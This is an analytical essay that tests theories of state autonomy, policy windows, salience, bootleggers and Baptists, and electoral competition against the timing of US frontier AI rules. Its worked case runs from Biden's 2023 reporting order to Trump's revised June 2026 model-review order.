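A reviewer of a later book by Finegold and Skocpol, writing for the Independent Institute, argued that the New Deal gave the country its first group of professional officials able to plan and manage a much larger economic role for government. The Department of Agriculture looks like at least a partial exception. But if the reviewer is broadly right, governments can build capacity during one crisis that officials use in the next. An AI emergency for which a government was unprepared might therefore have more effect on what officials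 did some years later than on their immediate response.

### When governments depend less on business

Skocpol also used the New Deal research to argue with Marxists. She recalls giving back-to-back talks about it at the University of Minnesota, saying "interest groups" to the political scientists and "classes" to the sociologists.

Marxists disagreed about why governments serve capitalists. Ralph Miliband emphasised capitalists' direct control over the state and political resources. Nicos Poulantzas thought the state would serve capitalism whether or not capitalists controlled its decisions, and that it needed some independence from them to do so. The two also disagreed about method. In *The Problem of the Capitalist State*, Poulantzas complained that Miliband used facts to rebut a rival theory of elites without first replacing its concepts. In *Poulantzas and the Capitalist State*, Miliband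 replied that Poulantzas was mainly offering a "reading" of Marx, Engels and Lenin.

Skocpol objects that Poulantzas assumed his conclusion, whatever the actual ties between officials and capitalists. The sociologist Fred Block offered a mechanism in a 1977 essay, which the socialist magazine Jacobin republished in 2020 as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. He argued that state managers, the people who run the government, depend on business confidence for economic growth. Capitalists can therefore block radical reform without organising, much as Lindblom argued.

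Block also explained that this dependence loosens during depressions and major wars. In a depression, companies have already cut their investment, so officials have less to fear from further cuts, and the public is demanding relief. In a major war, government orders keep factories busy even if investors are gloomy. In either case, officials can take on powers that business could normally block. When the emergency ends, officials need private investment again and business regains its influence.

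The Depression fits this account fairly well. Skocpol (1980) describes how it changed a federal government dominated by business into a "broker state" that also bargained with commercial farmers and organised labour. Although the government depended less on business, reformers still could not pass a fully social-democratic programme.

Block and Skocpol mean different things by a crisis. A serious AI accident might count as one for Skocpol, because it would give officials a reason to act. In Block's account, it would do little to free officials from their dependence on business, because the government would need AI investment as much after the accident as before. If that investment were driving economic growth, officials would have more to lose from strict rules than in a slump.

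A crash in AI investment could loosen the constraint. But it could also make officials more eager to rescue the industry, and the public might stop worrying about a technology that seemed to have failed. The comparison with war is even less certain. In the Second World War the American government could direct car makers to build tanks, but a government that needs frontier AI for its armed forces may depend on two or three companies. That dependence could increase the companies' influence unless officials have the legal power to compel them and are willing to use it.

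### Opposing one company for the sake of business

Marxists have a good answer to Skocpol, which is that officials may oppose particular firms to protect business as a whole. Suppose a government blocks the release of a dangerous model. Its developer loses money, but rival developers benefit if the public keeps trusting AI, and banks benefit if nobody uses the model to attack them. Both theories would predict this conflict with the developer, though Skocpol might attribute it to the officials' independence and a Marxist to the government's interest in protecting capitalism.

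Krasner tried to solve this problem by arguing that American foreign policy, above all in Vietnam, followed an anti-communist ideology too irrational to be serving business. Skocpol is unconvinced, because an imperial ideology could express the outlook of a class. Mitchell adds that the arguments for the war may have been inconsistent only because officials disagreed with each other or were defending a war they no longer believed in.

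Skocpol's stronger reply is that many Marxist theories are too general to explain why governments act differently in different countries or over short periods. If adopting an AI rule and repealing it would both serve capitalism, such a theory can't explain either decision. Skocpol also says these theories rule out genuine autonomy by definition, and Miliband (1983), in *State Power and Class Interests*, quotes an earlier version of that complaint while discussing her work.

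The industrial recovery programme is also awkward for Marxists to explain, since organised capitalists got the law they wanted but ended up weaker relative to unions. Marxists could answer that recognising unions made capitalism more stable in the long run, but they could say the same of almost any reform that capitalism survived.

The Marxist argument becomes more useful if someone says in advance which business interests a measure is supposed to serve. For instance, banks and hospitals that buy AI systems might want a safety rule that developers oppose. If those customers, the developers and the main business associations all opposed the rule, it would be much harder to argue that officials adopted it to serve business. If the customers lobbied for it, Stigler's theory might explain its adoption without assuming state autonomy.

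### Where the state ends

Mitchell claims that no clear line separates state from society, and his best example is one of Krasner's own cases. After the Second World War, Saudi Arabia demanded that Aramco, a consortium of American oil companies, raise its royalty payments from 12% to 50% of profits. The State Department helped Aramco use a loophole to treat the royalty as a foreign tax and subtract it from its US tax bill, so American taxpayers paid for the increase.

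In Krasner's interpretation, officials used the companies to subsidise a friendly monarchy while avoiding opposition in Congress. Mitchell replies that the companies were also using the government to protect their profits. He thinks the apparent separation between companies and government was useful because Aramco's private status helped disguise its part in foreign policy.

Mitchell also disputes Krasner's account of Iran, which nationalised the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951. American officials did not at first press Iran to let the oil companies in, and Krasner thought this mild response showed that they were acting independently of the companies. Mitchell says the companies cared more about stopping Iran from selling oil through independent dealers, which would have threatened their control of the market, and about ending an American criminal investigation into price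 fixing. The government met both wishes. It also helped enforce an embargo on Iranian oil and later organised a coup.

AI companies' public positions could be misleading in the same way. A developer that opposes a testing rule may care far more about keeping the results secret. If the final rule requires tests but keeps the results confidential, the developer may have got what it wanted most.

Skocpol treated Congress's resistance to Roosevelt's reforms in the late 1930s as evidence that political institutions have effects of their own. Mitchell points out that the resistance came largely from southern Democrats and other conservatives, whose power depended on the exclusion of Black voters and on organised local interests. When Congress fails to pass an AI bill, an outside interest may likewise have used congressional procedures to block it.

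He proposes studying how everyday practices, such as policing a border or running a courtroom, make the state look like a separate thing. That may work well for the history of states, but it is less useful for explaining the timing of particular rules.

The distinction is still useful even though the boundary is unclear. Jessop (2015), in *Crises, crisis-management and state restructuring*, quotes Mitchell on this point but still offers a working definition of the core of the state as a fairly unified set of institutions whose accepted role is to make and enforce decisions that bind everyone in a territory. An AI company can't put an export ban into force, even if it wrote the first draft.

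Mitchell says the distinction between state and society matters and that government agencies and corporations have real conflicts. Skocpol writes about particular groups of officials and warns against studying states in isolation from social groups, so her essay mostly avoids treating "the state" as one person with one set of wishes.

### What the theory predicts about AI

Skocpol offers no list of tests, but her essay and the studies behind it support five predictions:

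1. **Officials draft measures before companies ask for them.** This is what happened with the farm programme, and the industrial codes are the opposite case. Dated drafts, internal memos and lobbying records would be the best evidence. A company's proposal that predates the official one would count against the theory, as would evidence that officials got the idea from people the company funded.

2. **Officials take new initiatives in crises.** Crises that led to nothing count against this prediction, except where the government lacked the means to act. Jessop notes that a state in crisis can break into competing departments, so a crisis may also make officials less able to act together.

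3. **Insulated units lead.** Offices whose staff have few career or financial ties to AI companies should propose more measures that the companies oppose, particularly on security and foreign policy. Researchers need to measure those ties before they look at the results, or they will repeat Krasner's problem. An agency's reputation for expertise, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter emphasises, may give it independence even when its staff know the industry well.

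4. **Measures enlarge officials' own powers.** Skocpol expects this of all autonomous action. As it stands the prediction is weak, because almost any regulation gives some official more power. A better test is a choice between two remedies for the same danger. Officials acting on their own should usually prefer a licence that their agency issues to a liability rule that leaves enforcement to private lawsuits.

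5. **Autonomy fades or gives way to capture.** Officials may lose interest once the crisis passes, or lose the staff and powers they relied on. Companies may also learn to live with a rule and take over its administration, as the Farm Bureau did. Since some policies would fade under any theory, the repeal or weakening of a rule is useful evidence only if it follows a change of this kind. A rule that survived the end of the crisis, a change of staff and sustained lobbying would count against the prediction.

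## What else could explain when rules arrive?

Skocpol's theory predicts new rules after crises, but so do several theories in which officials have few aims of their own. A shocking event might give campaigners the chance they were waiting for, or make voters angry enough to worry politicians. Some firms might use the crisis to get a rule that suits them. Four rival accounts develop these possibilities and differ on what has to change before a government acts.

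### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon set out an influential account of policy timing in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described policymaking as three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream contains proposals for dealing with them, and the politics stream covers elections, interest groups and officials' sense of the public mood. A proposal has its best chance when the three briefly come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window.

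A disaster or a change of leaders can create an opportunity for new rules. Smaller political changes, such as the appointment of a judge or an argument between parties, can also matter, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" then present a proposal they already favour as the answer to whatever problem people are discussing.

A proposal usually has to exist before the policy window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can develop a new one, and that most windows close without major change. If Kingdon is right, a rule adopted after an AI accident should resemble a proposal that was already circulating, and it may fit the accident poorly.

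Kingdon used the term "focusing events" for shocks that draw attention to a problem. He included crises and disasters, but also powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences, and this breadth makes the idea hard to test. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) uses a much narrower definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the harm must fall mainly on one area or community. Policymakers and the public must learn of it at the same time.

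AI incidents may not fit this definition. A developer can discover a dangerous failure in its own model weeks before officials hear of it, and the harm from a faulty model may be spread across many countries. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, object that Birkland's definition would also exclude financial crises and pandemics. They count an event as focusing if it focuses public attention and elites struggle to control how the media present it. Their definition covers more politically important events, but makes it harder to identify a focusing event without already knowing its effects.

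Birkland avoids that problem by writing about *potential* focusing events, since nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get. Many events get attention without changing policy. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) give the example of American school shootings, which rarely lead to new policy because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. The third or fourth serious AI incident might therefore do more to prompt regulation than the first, even if it did less damage.

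Kingdon's account competes with state autonomy when outside campaigners wrote the proposal and persuaded officials to take it up. Both accounts can be true when the policy entrepreneur was an official. A policy window can explain why a rule passed in March instead of the previous year, but not whose proposal it was.

### What three earlier crises produced

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, examines what makes a crisis lead to lasting rules. It compares the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, using desk research and interviews with experts.

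The financial crisis led to the most rules. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to stabilise markets. Governments then adopted new capital requirements for banks and created an international monitoring body, the Financial Stability Board, and the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this response to four conditions: all the major economies suffered, experts understood how the damage spread, capable institutions already existed, and a few of them had the authority to act quickly.

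The WannaCry ransomware encrypted files and demanded payment to release them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical reputation helped it coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber crises. Very little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

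COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet it led to few lasting international arrangements for the next such threat. The World Health Organization had no enforcement powers, governments blamed each other, and many people distrusted the experts. Even the later Pandemic Agreement has only non-binding guidance, or none, on some critical matters, including fair access to vaccines.

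Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, technical expertise and monitoring systems. Of the three cases, WannaCry supports this best, because the same attack had different results where institutions differed. But agreement between countries is harder than reform within one, so institutions may explain only part of the difference.

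They chose the three cases to show different kinds of response, so we can't use them to estimate how often crises lead to rules. They also drew the four conditions from these cases and would need new cases to test the conditions. They study international coordination, whereas a single government can regulate AI companies on its own.

The finding about institutions also fits state autonomy and Kingdon's account equally well. Skocpol would expect a well-staffed agency to do more in a crisis, while Kingdon would expect a prepared proposal to do better, but agencies with experts often prepare such proposals. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know what the banks wanted in 2008 and who drafted the reforms they disliked.

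### When the public is watching

Culpepper (2010) argues that business loses influence over an issue as the public comes to care more about it, so the factor to watch is salience, or how much attention voters and the press give the issue. He developed the argument by studying the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, a subject few voters follow. Firms do well in this "quiet politics" because officials defer to their expertise and settle matters in committees where managers often sit.

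Political parties could in principle represent the public in those committees, but Culpepper (2012) points out in *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay* that they have little reason to build expertise or promote reforms while neither voters nor the media care. When salience rises, parties can win votes by taking on business and lose votes by being seen to help it.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is an example of how this can affect timing. The proposal had stalled before Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence had been accessing ordinary people's data held by technology firms. According to the British magazine Prospect, the commissioner Viviane Reding then promoted the law as Europe's answer to the scandal, and only ten members of the European Parliament voted against it in March 2014. The scandal can explain why the proposal revived, but officials had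 written it beforehand. The case therefore fits the arguments of Culpepper, Kingdon and, at least in part, Skocpol.

Culpepper and colleagues tested the first step of the argument with an experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They surveyed people, then in a later survey assigned some of them to read real news coverage of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data. In all four countries, reading the coverage increased support for regulating technology companies and made the issue more important to people. Anger accounted for part of the change in support. People for whom the issue became more important were also more willing to take political action on it.

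The researchers decided who read the coverage, so they can be fairly confident that it caused the change in opinion, but the link with political action is only a correlation. The experiment also didn't test whether politicians respond, and outside an experiment many people would never read a long article about a data breach.

*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) makes the argument with more qualifications. Business can still win when the public is watching, especially if firms are united. Swiss business associations helped defeat an inheritance tax in a popular vote by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. Where firms are divided, a government can set them against each other. After the financial crisis, once British banks realised that David Cameron's government would impose structural reforms, each fought for its own exemptions instead of defending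 their common interests.

The state's dependence on investment also varies by industry. Culpepper describes how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but kept making deals with German carmakers, whose factories were central to its growth plans. A government that sees AI as its main source of growth might similarly protect developers, even if voters disliked them as much as Hungarians disliked banks.

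The salience account predicts that rules will arrive after public concern rises and that firms will regain influence once it falls, for example while officials write the technical standards. The state autonomy account predicts that officials will overrule companies even on obscure measures. If they do so repeatedly on technical export rules that hardly any voter has heard of, salience can't be the reason.

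### When some firms want the rule

The economist Bruce Yandle expected companies to oppose costly regulation until he went to work for the American government in 1976, reviewing proposed rules. He found that industry representatives didn't always object, and some feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws removed their competition for a day. The two groups didn't need to cooperate or like each other.

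This adds to Stigler's theory. A politician can't easily defend a law by saying it makes bootleggers richer, but the Baptists provide a respectable public reason for it.

Yandle treats existing regulation as a fairly stable bargain that lasts until something changes what the participants want or what the government is willing to supply. Changes in technology, costs, population or available information can alter what participants want. For example, AT&T's telephone monopoly became less attractive once microwave and satellite links offered better opportunities elsewhere. On the government's side, Yandle lists changes in how agencies are organised and in which legislators oversee them. He thinks reform is more likely when institutions are already changing for other reasons.

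His examples are mostly about removing rules, so applying them to new AI laws takes some care. But the same logic applies to adopting rules. A developer might support compulsory testing after building its own testing team, or oppose limits on open models after deciding to release one. In either case, the company's position should change before the policy does.

An article from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that argues for private governance of AI, applies the theory to safety laws. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. The article reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023. This price competition gives large developers a motive to support rules with high fixed costs, which could protect them from smaller rivals.

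Large developers might want regulation because it burdens their rivals, but that doesn't show they obtained a particular law for this reason. The design of recent laws also fits the argument poorly. California's frontier law, for example, applies its main duties to large developers, so small rivals avoid most of the cost. A company that backed regulation to hurt its competitors would normally want the opposite, unless its target was another large company.

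Yandle also reports research that counts against agency independence. One study found that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, was less likely to act against firms based in the districts of congressmen who oversaw it. An agency may therefore look independent of industry as a whole while avoiding certain companies. Yandle still left some room for autonomy, because he thought individual officials and their ideas could make "a very great difference". In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he later described his theory as "perhaps novel but crude".

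### Competition for votes

A simpler possibility is that politicians regulate AI because they think it will help them win elections. In the standard version of this theory, parties compete for the voters in the middle, who decide which party gets a majority. If those voters want AI companies regulated, both parties have a reason to offer regulation, however much the companies spend on lobbying. Culpepper cites Torben Iversen and David Soskice as recent defenders of the view that decisive voters rather than business lobbies determine economic policy.

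The theory predicts that politicians will act after opinion shifts, when an election is close or when a rival takes up the issue. It doesn't easily explain long periods when voters are worried but politicians don't act. The R Street Institute article cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits as high, yet Congress hadn't passed a frontier safety law. Culpepper would explain this by saying that voters can follow only a few issues, so they influence policy only on those. People who worry about AI may also disagree about what to do, or may not want any of the proposed bills.

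Elections can also influence politicians before voters show much interest. Culpepper and colleagues quote the political scientist V. O. Key, who thought that governments worry most about latent opinion, meaning views the public might suddenly start to act on. A minister might regulate AI early for fear of being blamed after an accident. From outside, this would look just like state autonomy, because nobody had asked for the rule. Private polling or a memo about the next election might distinguish the two.

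Election results, including those of November 2026, are limited evidence because a candidate who supports AI regulation may win for other reasons. A politician who changed position after seeing a poll on AI or facing an opponent who campaigned on it would be better evidence.

### Telling the explanations apart

All these accounts can explain why a government regulated AI, so to tell them apart we have to look at what they imply about how it happened. Skocpol's theory implies five predictions about AI policy. The table compares the evidence we should expect under state autonomy and under each rival account.

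| Account | Drafts | Meeting records | Firms' positions | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State autonomy | Officials write them before outsiders ask | Officials set the aims and firms respond | Leading firms object, or officials persuade them | After a crisis, or after an agency gains staff or powers |
| Policy windows and focusing events | An older proposal returns with a new justification | Policy entrepreneurs link the proposal to the current problem | Firms may take any position | Soon after a disaster or political change, before attention moves on |
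| Salience | Terms get stricter as attention grows | Party leaders take over from specialists | Firms object, lose and try again later | After press coverage and public concern rise |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | Some clauses burden particular competitors | Firms and moral campaigners both ask for the rule | Firms that gain support it and their rivals object | After technology, costs or institutions change |
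| Electoral competition | Terms follow party promises or polling | Campaign advisers and vulnerable legislators take part | Firms' views matter less than voters' | Near an election, or after a rival takes up the issue |

Dates are often the easiest evidence to find, but they are the least useful for telling the five accounts apart. If a serious AI accident happened six months before an election and a new law followed, all five could explain the timing.

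### Weighing the evidence in one case

Process tracing means testing explanations of a single case against evidence about the sequence of decisions within it. A piece of evidence supports one explanation over another only if we would be more likely to find it under that explanation. One way to make this explicit is to multiply the odds between two explanations by how much likelier the evidence is under one of them:

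new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under A ÷ chance of the evidence under B)

Suppose a country adopts a law requiring companies to test AI models before release, and only two explanations are possible. Either officials wanted the law for their own reasons (autonomy), or the largest developers wanted it and got officials to adopt it (industry demand). A researcher starts by giving each explanation a probability of 50%.

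The researcher then finds an official draft that predates any request by firms. She thinks she would find such a draft 60% of the time under autonomy and 20% of the time under industry demand. Because the draft is three times as likely under autonomy, the odds of autonomy rise from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Next she finds letters showing that the largest firms wanted the rule. She would expect such evidence 90% of the time under industry demand and 30% of the time under autonomy, because firms sometimes welcome what officials were going to do anyway. The letters are therefore three times as likely under industry demand, which returns the odds to 1 to 1 and lowers the probability of autonomy back to 50%.

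The percentages are judgements, and another researcher could choose different ones. Someone who initially gave autonomy a 20% chance would reach only 43% after finding the draft. Writing the numbers down at least shows whether two people disagree about the evidence or about their starting estimates.

The calculation also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know which explanation is true, but they might not be. If officials wrote the early draft because they already knew what the firms wanted, the draft is much weaker evidence of autonomy than it first seemed. Both explanations could also be wrong, since a public scandal could have led officials and firms to support the rule at the same time.

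If the researcher searched the archive thoroughly and found no early draft, that would also be evidence. The odds would move to 2 to 1 in favour of industry demand, because she would expect to find nothing 80% of the time under that explanation and 40% under autonomy. This inference holds only if officials would have kept the draft and let her see it.

### Crises without rules and rules without crises

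A study of one law, however careful, can't show that crises generally lead to laws. Researchers tend to study laws that passed and then look backwards for a cause. If something alarming happens in AI every few months, they will nearly always find such an event shortly before a law passed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that eight out of ten AI laws passed within six months of a serious incident. If eight out of ten randomly chosen dates also fell within six months of one, the pattern would be no evidence that incidents affect when laws pass. To test whether they do, we have to count the incidents that no law followed, as well as the laws that no incident preceded.

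Testing whether crises explain when rules arrive requires a list of them compiled without looking at what governments did next. Otherwise researchers will remember the crises that led to legislation and forget the rest. Birkland's definition of a focusing event is useful because it relies on features of the event, such as suddenness and harm, rather than its political effects.

Crises that didn't lead to rules can show what else is necessary. If two countries with equally worried voters had similar incidents, and only the one with an expert agency acted, that would support the importance of state capacity. To test whether a crisis is necessary, we can look for rules that arrived without one. The European Commission's 2021 proposal of the AI Act is one candidate, although it might count as a response to slower changes in technology and opinion.

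Governments also watch each other, so their decisions aren't all independent tests. DeLeo and colleagues note that the experience of nearby jurisdictions can affect policy. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) describes governments using AI rules to compete with one another, while companies try to influence the rules or exploit the differences between them. If one American state copies another's law, counting both laws as responses to the same crisis would exaggerate the evidence. No direct test of state autonomy on frontier AI seems to have been published, although a thorough search might find one.

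## Why did the White House adopt, repeal and then revive oversight of frontier AI?

In October 2023 President Biden required companies to report on their most powerful AI models, and President Trump ended the requirement on his first day back in office. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models, twelve days after refusing to sign almost the same text. Party politics can explain why Trump undid Biden's policy, but not why he reversed himself on the 2026 order.

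### A reporting duty without a disaster

Most of Biden's order gave instructions to federal agencies, but one part bound companies. That part relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from firms. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

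No publicly known model had used that much computing power at the time, so the duty placed little burden on companies at first. The duty also gave officials no power to delay a release. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* describes the order as light-touch and heavily reliant on voluntary commitments.

No AI disaster preceded Biden's October 2023 executive order, but ChatGPT had appeared eleven months earlier and drawn wide public attention, which fits the salience account. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led much of the White House's work on AI, said that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had also added to Biden's worries. Kingdon defines focusing events broadly enough that the film could count as one.

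Several AI companies had accepted some oversight before Biden issued his order, so he did not clearly override them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release and share information about risks. The order made part of that promise a legal duty. NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Google and Meta, attacked the order as red tape, so a company could endorse the order's aims publicly while its trade association opposed the details.

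White House staff wrote the order, but a leading developer had publicly proposed something stronger months before. That sequence suggests agreement between officials and companies at least as strongly as it suggests officials acting alone. The order also counts against the prediction that officials take new initiatives in crises, unless surprise at ChatGPT counts as a crisis. It fits the prediction that officials enlarge their powers, since they used an old emergency law to get information that companies could otherwise have kept private.

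### Repeal after an election

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of others from the Biden years. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes this as a signal that the new administration wanted a lighter approach to AI. Three days later Trump told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo anything that held back American AI.

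In July 2025 the White House published an action plan centred on beating China. Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025) describes orders Trump signed the same day to promote AI exports, speed up data centre construction and keep "woke" AI out of federal contracts. In December he signed another order, aimed at state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome.

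The election explains the repeal better than any development in AI. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, and Trump carried it out before his officials had time to study how the reporting worked. If salience explained the repeal, public concern would have fallen first, and there is little sign that it had.

Companies may still have influenced Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order. The Washington Post's reporting, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), describes Elon Musk, the venture capitalist David Sacks and major AI companies as key political donors to Trump's side. Donors who disliked the order backed a candidate who repealed it, which fits Stigler's theory. But Trump also reversed many Biden policies unrelated to AI, so he might well have revoked this one without their money.

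The repeal fits Skocpol's theory poorly because the permanent state changed so little. The agencies that had received the companies' reports remained, and one of them, the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute, kept testing models under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In early 2026 the department announced agreements with leading developers to test their models before release. Officials still had some access to new models after the legal duty ended, which shows how much of the earlier arrangement had depended on the companies' cooperation.

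### From Mythos to a draft order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company kept it from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to a small group of partners so that they could repair their systems first. The news set off a scramble inside the administration, according to *Trump signs order designed to give government early look at powerful AI* (Duncan and Zakrzewski, 2026).

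Mythos is an unusual focusing event. Nobody had used it for a major attack, but its potential for harm alarmed officials. It fits Birkland's definition poorly because Anthropic knew about the danger before anyone else and chose when to announce it, and because the software at risk was used everywhere.

This gave Anthropic unusual influence over the agenda. Other evidence soon supported its claims, which a sceptic might have thought exaggerated because the company has generally argued for stricter regulation. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that tests by OpenAI and by the British government's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Anthropic's model. Officials therefore had good reason to expect more such models, even if they distrusted Anthropic.

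The administration was already controlling access to Mythos without formal rules. Kahn cites press reports that the White House blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, but did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5. A developer might want an order partly because it could make such control more predictable.

Officials agreed on the need to respond but not on who should lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the early response. The Commerce Department wanted to stay in charge of testing models, but the intelligence agencies wanted that job too. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him and said the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

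The draft that came out of these arguments was mild. It mostly directed the government to improve its own cyber defences. Developers could also choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days early, so that agencies could look for dangerous capabilities and prepare. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Frazier and the former White House adviser Dean Ball had already proposed a similar "kick the tires" period, and that the draft extended the testing CAISI was doing by agreement.

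The draft also had no procedure for the hardest question, what to do if a review found a model dangerous. The day before the planned signing, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the order would postpone that question. The order Trump eventually signed has no such procedure either.

### Who stopped the signing?

The White House invited the leaders of several technology companies to a ceremony on the afternoon of 21 May, but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

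Most accounts give Sacks a central role. He had been Trump's AI and crypto czar until March, when he left to co-chair a council that advises the president on science and technology, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Officials briefed him on the draft that week, and he told them he could accept it but wanted a shorter review.

David Sacks began to object to the AI order on Wednesday night. According to a senior White House official quoted in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning without anyone's knowledge "and derailed it".

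Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating and that reviews would slow them down, which would benefit China. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice, or that a later president would make it compulsory by law. Officials who had worked on the draft replied that minor updates would not face delays, and that a future president could write a new order anyway. The second reply is legally correct, but a future president would find it easier to compel reviews if the agencies, tests and habits already existed.

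The roles of Musk and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg are much less clear. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that they spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before the cancellation. Semafor also credits them, along with Sacks, and describes an effort to win over staff at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

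Musk and Meta denied it. Musk wrote on X that he still did not know what the order contained and that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only after that decision.

The Washington Post's account partly supports them. It opens by attributing the decision to calls with industry leaders, but then gives a more detailed sequence from one person. According to that person, Trump postponed the signing after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders. He spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg later that afternoon, and only afterwards told staff that the order could not move forward. If that sequence is right, Musk and Zuckerberg can't have caused the postponement, though they may have made Trump less willing to reschedule.

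Everyone in this dispute had a reason to give a slanted account. Officials who had lost the argument could blame an outsider for going behind their backs, while Musk and Zuckerberg had reason to avoid looking as if they controlled the president. White House call logs could settle the timing, but under federal law the public can't request presidential records until five years after a president leaves office. For now, there is strong evidence for Sacks's call but only weak evidence that Musk or Zuckerberg changed the decision.

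Four people gave Cai and colleagues another explanation for the delay, saying it was partly because several chief executives could not come to the signing at short notice. That may have made it easier to postpone, but it can't be the main reason, because Trump later signed the order in private. If he had only wanted the executives to attend, he would presumably have arranged another ceremony.

A source also told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". This is plausible, and it would make Sacks less important, since it takes little influence to persuade someone of what he already believes. But Trump disliked regulation just as much on Wednesday, when his staff sent out the invitations, so Sacks's call is the best explanation for why he acted on that dislike the next morning.

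The industry was divided over the order that day. OpenAI supported its outlines, and Kahn reports that Anthropic had also indicated support. Officials were divided as well. Hassett had suggested licensing, while his deputy, Ryan Baasch, pushed for wording that ruled it out. This plainly did not meet Caughey and colleagues' requirement that officials share one set of goals, so Sacks could win by persuading one person.

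Sacks is difficult to classify because he was both a venture capitalist passing on companies' complaints and a presidential adviser who believed in fast AI development. The cancellation looks like a dispute inside the state if he counts as an official, but like lobbying if he counts as an investor. He illustrates the blurred boundary between state and society that Timothy Mitchell described, and his ties to the industry mean that he fails Trimberger's test of insulation.

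### What changed in the text

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. Readers can compare the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), with the leaked draft, which Gizmodo printed in full in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

| Provision | Unsigned May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
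| Government access before a developer shares a covered model with other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce's part in designing the review | Agencies consult the director of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through that director |
| Who designs the review | Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) | The same |
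| Who sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | The same |
| Who sets the threshold for a covered model | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting others | The same |
| Basis for the threshold | A classified test of cyber capabilities | The same |
| Compulsory licensing | The section on reviews does not authorise it | The same |

Apart from the first two rows, the texts differ only in small changes of wording. Pompilio (2026) calls them "nearly identical" in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

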